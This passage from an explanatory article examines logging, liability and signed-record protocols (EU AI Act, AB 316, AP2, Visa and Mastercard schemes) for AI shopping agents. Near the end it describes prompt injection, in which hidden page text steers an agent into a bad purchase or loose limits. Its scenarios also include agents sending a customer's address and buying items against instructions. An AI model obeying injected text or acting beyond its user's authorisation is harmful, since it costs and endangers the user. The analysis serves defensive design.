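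These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Most systems on the market before those dates will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

A shopping agent normally isn't a high-risk system. The list includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, but not buying shirts or answering messages about a keyboard. What matters is the system's intended purpose, so an agent's status can change. If an employer set up a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the agent would probably become high-risk, and the employer could take on the provider's duties. (Cars largely fall outside these rules because they have their own, including those on handover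 logs.)

Article 12 requires logs to name people only for "high-risk AI systems referred to in point 1 (a), of Annex III", which are systems for remote biometric identification. An example is a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a police watch list. Its log must include "the identification of the natural persons involved in the verification of the results", meaning the people who check a match. It must also show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and which input data led to a match.

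For every other high-risk system, Article 12 gives the log's purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but doesn't list the fields it must contain. So a log could probably comply without a "source" column showing whether a person or the AI gave each command.

Regulators can demand the logs of a high-risk system, but these articles don't give the same right to a person the system affected. That person would need a GDPR access request or a court order.

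One part of the Act, Article 50, does apply to consumer agents. Since August 2026, it has required companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If the agent that shared Jonas's address had labelled its message, the buyer would have had evidence that an AI sent it, but the label wouldn't have shown whether Jonas approved it.

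### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. Proving that the AI acted alone is therefore less useful to them. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, including carelessness if the claim depends on it.

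Suppose a removal company lets an employee and an AI agent share an email account, and one of them sends a customer's new address to her violent ex-husband. If the employee sent it carelessly, the company is generally liable, because employers are responsible for what their staff do at work. If the agent sent it, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The customer may still have to show that the company set up the agent carelessly, but the company gains fairly little by proving which of them sent the email.

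Whether the user or the agent acted can still matter a great deal to the agent's provider. AB 316 allows the provider to blame the user, which it could do with a log showing that the user typed the message.

Records matter to users too. A user sued over an agent's message can't escape liability just by showing that the agent wrote it alone. But a log with no instruction to send the message could help the user answer an accusation of deliberate harm and avoid punitive damages. A user who wants money back for the shirt has to show that the agent placed the order and that they had told it not to. AB 316 doesn't help them prove either fact.

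### The case against broad logging duties

Storage cost is a weak objection to requiring records of a short list of actions, but a stronger objection to requiring that everything be kept. If 10 million people each had an agent that took 50 actions a day, a year of entries at 500 bytes per action would take up about 91 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $22,000 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping a 200-kilobyte screenshot of every action would add about $8.8 million a year.

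The larger costs are likely to be for staff who build the system, secure it and answer requests. A big provider can spread those costs over millions of users, but a two-person start-up can't. The costs are hardest to justify for people who run an agent at home. Under the June draft, they would have to register with a federal agency and keep records that only they had a right to see.

A more serious objection is that the records could be used for surveillance. A full log could show which doctor someone booked, what they bought and whom they wrote to. Police or a spouse's divorce lawyer might seek it, and anyone who shares the account might be able to read it. It would also include messages from people who never chose to use an agent. The draft bars agents from using this data for advertising or profiling and lets users have records deleted. But a court could still order a provider to keep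 them, as happened with ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

Stored logs are also a target for thieves. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. A leak of an agent's logs could do more harm if they contained the cookies or access tokens for a user's accounts. A thief could use these to place orders as the user, and the shop might be unable to tell the thief, the agent and the user apart. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* argued that the privacy and security protections the June draft depended on were not yet in place.

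These are strong reasons not to require providers to keep screenshots, whole web pages and a model's reasoning for years. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a duty to keep the user's instructions and a list of commands, with their times and sources, for the few months in which someone might dispute a payment. Access tokens don't belong in that list, and a provider can leave them out. Meta says it already keeps a full audit trail of what Muse does, so the main change for a company like Meta would be having to show the record to its users.

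## Signed records held by more than one party

A law can make an agent provider keep a log, but the provider could still change an entry before handing the log over. Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures can make such changes detectable, but only if someone other than the provider holds part of the record.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns any text or file into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it impractical to find a second text with the same hash. Someone who kept only the hash of a 500-page log could therefore check years later whether the log had changed.

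A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign a text. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody changes the text, the check fails, and only someone with the private key can sign the new version.

Signatures might have helped the subpostmasters in the Horizon scandal, whose accounts could contain transactions inserted by Fujitsu's staff. If every transaction had needed a signature from a key that only the subpostmaster could use, an inserted one would have been identifiable by its lack of a valid signature.

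### A log that reveals later changes

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose Jonas's agent provider keeps such a log of his marketplace account. These hashes are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash if someone edits entry 2 |
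|---|---|---|
| 1. User accepts $40 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Agent sends address | b093 | 4fa8 |
| 3. Agent replies "I'm here" | e25d | 19c6 |

That evening the provider deposits the latest hash, e25d, with an outside auditor. A week later, an employee changes "agent" to "user" in entry 2. Whether anyone can tell depends on how thorough the employee is:

- If the employee changes only the text, a checker combines 7c1e with the edited entry and gets 4fa8, but the log still has b093.
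- If the employee also replaces b093 with 4fa8, entry 2 passes the check and entry 3 fails, because its hash should now be 19c6.
- If the employee recalculates every hash from entry 2 onwards, the whole log passes. Only the auditor's copy of e25d shows that something has changed.

A developer that keeps every copy of the hashes can rewrite the whole chain, and a laptop can recalculate a million entries in seconds. The developer could also delete the last entry, and the shorter chain would show no errors. If a company calls its log tamper-evident but deposits no hashes with an outside party, it is asking for about as much trust as it would without the hashes.

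The auditor learns nothing about Jonas's messages from the hash e25d, so privacy and trade secrets are poor reasons to refuse to deposit it. Jonas could even keep the hash on his own phone. In that case the provider should sign it, because otherwise the provider could later claim that he had made it up.

Deposits don't protect entries made since the last one, so a provider that deposits a hash every hour can still rewrite up to an hour of the log. An entry that was false from the start also gets a valid hash. A mismatch proves that the log has changed, but restoring the original text would require a full copy held by someone outside the company.

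### How Google's payment protocol divides the evidence

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives several companies signed records while a purchase is taking place. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised an agent to do. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. A Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket. (PayPal describes an earlier version with different names, including an "Intent Mandate" for purchases approved in advance.)

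The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. A user who is present at checkout approves the finished basket. Otherwise, the user approves "open" mandates containing limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

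Suppose a user wants up to two tickets for no more than €90 each:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with those limits and its own public key. The user reads and approves them on the trusted surface.
2. When sales open, the ticket shop offers two seats for €170 and signs the offer.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain the hash of that offer and refer back to the user's limits.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate against the limits before it releases anything. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate.
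5. The shop and its payment processor return receipts.

If the agent tries to buy three tickets, the check should fail, and the shop has to return a receipt with an error message. The purchase leaves these records:

| Record | Who signs it | Who may be able to produce it later |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | shop | agent, shop |
| Open mandates | user or agent provider | agent; other companies have the parts they checked |
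| Closed Checkout Mandate | agent, or the user or agent provider if the user is present | agent, shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | same | agent, credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Checkout receipt | shop | agent, shop |
| Payment receipt | payment processor | agent, credential provider, card network, payment processor |

In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the offer's hash, compares it with both mandates, and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If the provider's copy now shows four tickets for €340, it won't match the shop's. The offer's hash is also the payment's transaction ID, so the bank and the shop can find each other's records without searching by time and amount.

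A user who had told the agent not to buy a shirt would not have approved a mandate to pay for it, so an AP2 payment should have failed. But the agent might still have bought the shirt from a shop that also takes ordinary orders from logged-in accounts.

The user is missing from the last column because AP2 doesn't list them among those who can produce the records. A user who wants the records would have to ask one of the companies. The specification also leaves out how long anyone must keep the records, how to retrieve them and how to resolve the dispute. It notes that an automatic way to request the Checkout Mandate by transaction ID would be very useful, but leaves it for later.

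A more serious weakness is that the agent provider can sign for the user. Companies that check a mandate can accept a signature from a provider on a trusted list instead of one made with the user's own key. The provider is then the only witness to what its customer approved. The other companies' copies stop it from changing its account later, but they can't show that the account was true. One company may also play several or all of the protocol's roles, which would leave fewer independent copies.

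Limits that cover several purchases are harder to enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. If it has already spent $260 at three shops, a fourth shop won't see that a $60 order exceeds the limit. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, published a draft in September that would let companies register and look up what a consumer authorised (EMVCo (2026)). EMVCo may also add a marker showing that an agent took part in a payment, similar to a "source" column.

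AP2 has a similar problem with single purchases. It forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the earlier attempt failed, but lets payment companies decide whether to block a second use. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites later research that adds single-use enforcement to the protocol.

### Visa, Mastercard and signed requests

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly identifies who is visiting a shop. The agent's developer registers a public key in a directory that Visa runs, and the agent signs its requests to shops with the matching private key.

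The technique comes from two pieces of web engineering. HTTP Message Signatures is a standard for signing parts of a web request, and Web Bot Auth is a proposal for using it to identify bots and agents. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, checks such a request for a shop. Their example signature covers the site and the page and is valid for one hour. It also contains a random value for one-time use and a label for the purpose of the visit. Cloudflare does the following:

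- fetches the agent's public key from the directory
- confirms that the signature hasn't expired
- rejects the request if it has recently seen the same random value
- checks whether the label declares browsing or paying
- verifies the signature

Anyone can copy and reuse a browser's user-agent string, but a copy of this signature soon stops working because Cloudflare rejects repeats. A shop that stores the signed requests has good evidence that a particular agent's key was used. It can't assume that unsigned requests came from humans, though, because many agents don't sign theirs.

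The signature alone does not seem enough to verify that an agent has the user's permission to act, although Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* presents it as a way to do so. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an approved agent sends three kinds of data: whether it wants product details or a purchase, whether the customer already has an account with the shop, and optional payment information. A shop could receive all three without learning that the user had said "don't spend more than €90".

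Mastercard's Agent Pay signs requests in the same way. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which is closer to AP2. It links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one record, according to Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. The user confirms the instructions with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, before the agent can complete a purchase. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* still labels the specification a draft, version 0.1.

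Mastercard says the record could help resolve disputes. But when Fortune asked who would be responsible if an agent bought the wrong thing, the company pointed back to the record and didn't name anyone (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*).

### Adoption so far

The companies have made more progress on standards than on getting people to use them. In April 2026 Google and Mastercard gave AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The Alliance is turning them into shared specifications, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group doing that work (FIDO Alliance (2026)).

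Other standards compete or overlap with these. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) describes one from a group that includes Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). That would matter for evidence, because a shop that can't read an agent's mandate may record only an ordinary order. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are trying to make their protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

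In December 2025 Visa predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. In September 2026 its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, saw agents being adopted for shopping "but not yet for autonomous payments", according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*. Later that month Mastercard introduced a virtual card that agents can use without asking before each purchase.

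Surveys suggest that most shoppers aren't ready for this, although the results depend on the question:

| Who was asked | Result |
|---|---|
| US and UK fashion shoppers | 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval, under conditions set in advance |
| US consumers | 23% trust generative AI to handle payments |
| Consumers surveyed by PYMNTS | 37% would let agents authorise payments; 56% would let them search and compare |

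The first figure comes from research that the payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned, the second from Visa (2026), and the third from PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

This caution helps with evidence, because a shopper who insists on approving the final basket signs for the exact items and price. That signature is much easier to interpret than one given last month for a set of limits.

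### Luitel's five requirements

AP2 covers purchases, but agents also send messages, move files and fill in forms. In August 2026 Aashis Luitel proposed five requirements for agents' tasks in general, in the Fortune article that used the shirt example. AP2 meets some of them. The last column is an assessment based on its specification:

| Requirement | What it means | How far AP2 goes |
|---|---|---|
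| Binding | a signed record ties together the user's account, the agent and the task | ties the approval to the agent's key |
| Task limits | the provider turns the request into rules that other companies can check | does this for purchases |
| Linking reference | every company stores the same code for the task | links the basket to the payment, but not to the agent's earlier steps |
| Check before each action | the company receiving a request tests it against the rules | checks at checkout and payment |
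| Tamper-evident records | each company can show whether its records have changed | covers mandates and receipts |

Luitel also proposes that the provider keep the user's original words beside the rules it derived from them. If someone asks for "a cheap hotel near the station" and the agent turns that into "up to €200 within 5 km", an investigator could see where the misunderstanding began. AP2 leaves out how an agent turns a request into a mandate, and many honest mistakes are likely to happen at that step.

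In Luitel's design, the user would see and approve the rules before the agent started, and get a plain-language receipt at the end. The receipt would give them their own record of the outcome, which AP2 doesn't guarantee. But the provider signs the record of what the user approved, so that record has the same weakness as AP2's trusted lists, and the user's own signature would be better evidence.

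### NIST starts with agents inside organisations

In February 2026 NIST asked for comments on a possible project about agents' identity and permissions. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers much of the same ground as Luitel. It asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to connect an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, and how to make the agent log its actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner".

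The project would begin with agents inside organisations, where staff have more control over the agents and the systems they use. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. Booth and colleagues say only that future stages "could" cover public-facing or individual agents.

The project would begin with employers' own agents, which makes sense for a laboratory that has to build a working demonstration. But an employer can usually collect all the logs of its own agent, so this is the case where divided evidence causes the least trouble. NIST has postponed the harder case, in which a shopper's agent visits a stranger's website.

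The agency received more than 600 responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the project was still only planned in November. The AI AGENT Act would give NIST a deadline for consumer agents if Congress passed it.

### What a valid signature can't show

A signature can't show that the user understood what they approved. Someone might approve "up to €90 per ticket" without noticing that the limit excludes booking fees, or touch the sensor just because a prompt appeared. The trusted surface is supposed to obtain informed consent, but the signature looks the same whether the user read the screen for a minute or a tenth of a second.

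A signed record also can't show that the device was working as its owner intended. Malicious software could display €40 and have the user sign for €400. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, notes that possession of a key shows that someone controls a secret, but not which program was running or whether it behaved as authorised.

A chain of hashes also doesn't show that the log is complete. If the agent sends a message through a tool that isn't connected to the log, every hash will still be correct. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the surrounding software, not the agent, must store a log entry before it lets an action run. The paper concludes that every action must then have a record. That holds only for actions that pass through the system, so a second company's records are still a useful check. If a shop has an order that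 doesn't appear in the provider's log, the log is probably incomplete.

Finally, an agent can sign a purchase because text on a web page misled it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the page might contain hidden text stating that one overpriced seller is the only safe choice. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent these attacks and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The user's limits cap the loss, but an agent with a €90 limit could still buy an €89 ticket for a seat behind a pillar, and all the signatures on the purchase would be valid.

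The attack could also come earlier, when the agent drafts the limits that the user approves. A misled agent could propose loose limits, and the user would be the main safeguard. Stricter software doesn't fully solve this either. The system in *Bounded Agents* blocked every attempt to steal data in tests on two sets of simulated attacks, but its design doesn't cover harmful actions within the agent's permissions. To find out why the agent bought that ticket, an investigator would need the page it read and the rest of the provider's log.

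### The privacy cost of linked records

A shared reference code helps an investigator match records, but it also helps companies build a profile of a customer. If a shop and a bank both store the same code, they can combine what they know about the customer without guessing which records belong together.

AP2 tries to limit what each company receives. Through "selective disclosure", the agent reveals only the parts of a mandate that a company needs to check, and the rest appears as hashes. For example, a ticket shop doesn't have to learn that the same mandate also covers a hotel. The trusted surface may also add decoy hashes so the shop can't count the hidden items.

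Hashes of short texts need extra protection because people can guess the texts. If a mandate hides "maximum €90" as a plain hash, a shop could hash every price from €1 to €1,000 and look for a match, which would take less than a second. AP2 therefore requires a long random value, called a salt, in the hidden item before hashing. A shop that doesn't have the salt can't test its guesses. Randomness in the shop's signature protects the offer itself from guessing in the same way.

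These measures don't stop the shop and the bank from matching the records they already have. According to AP2, the shared hash lets companies join the mandates in a dispute, but they could use the same hash just as well for marketing. AP2 leaves other sharing to agreements between companies, so any ban on it has to come from a contract or privacy law. Luitel proposes a random task reference that contains no name or account number, expires quickly and is visible only to the companies involved in the task. This would make it harder to track someone across tasks, but each company would still have to keep the old reference for as long as a dispute might arise.

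Users may also want to delete entries, and a hash chain can allow this without hiding the deletion. In Jonas's log, the provider could erase the text of entry 2 and keep its hash, b093. A checker could still use b093 to verify entry 3, and would see that an entry was missing. The provider would have to salt its entries and erase the salt with the text, because otherwise someone could guess a message as short as "Agent sends address" and check the guess against the hash.
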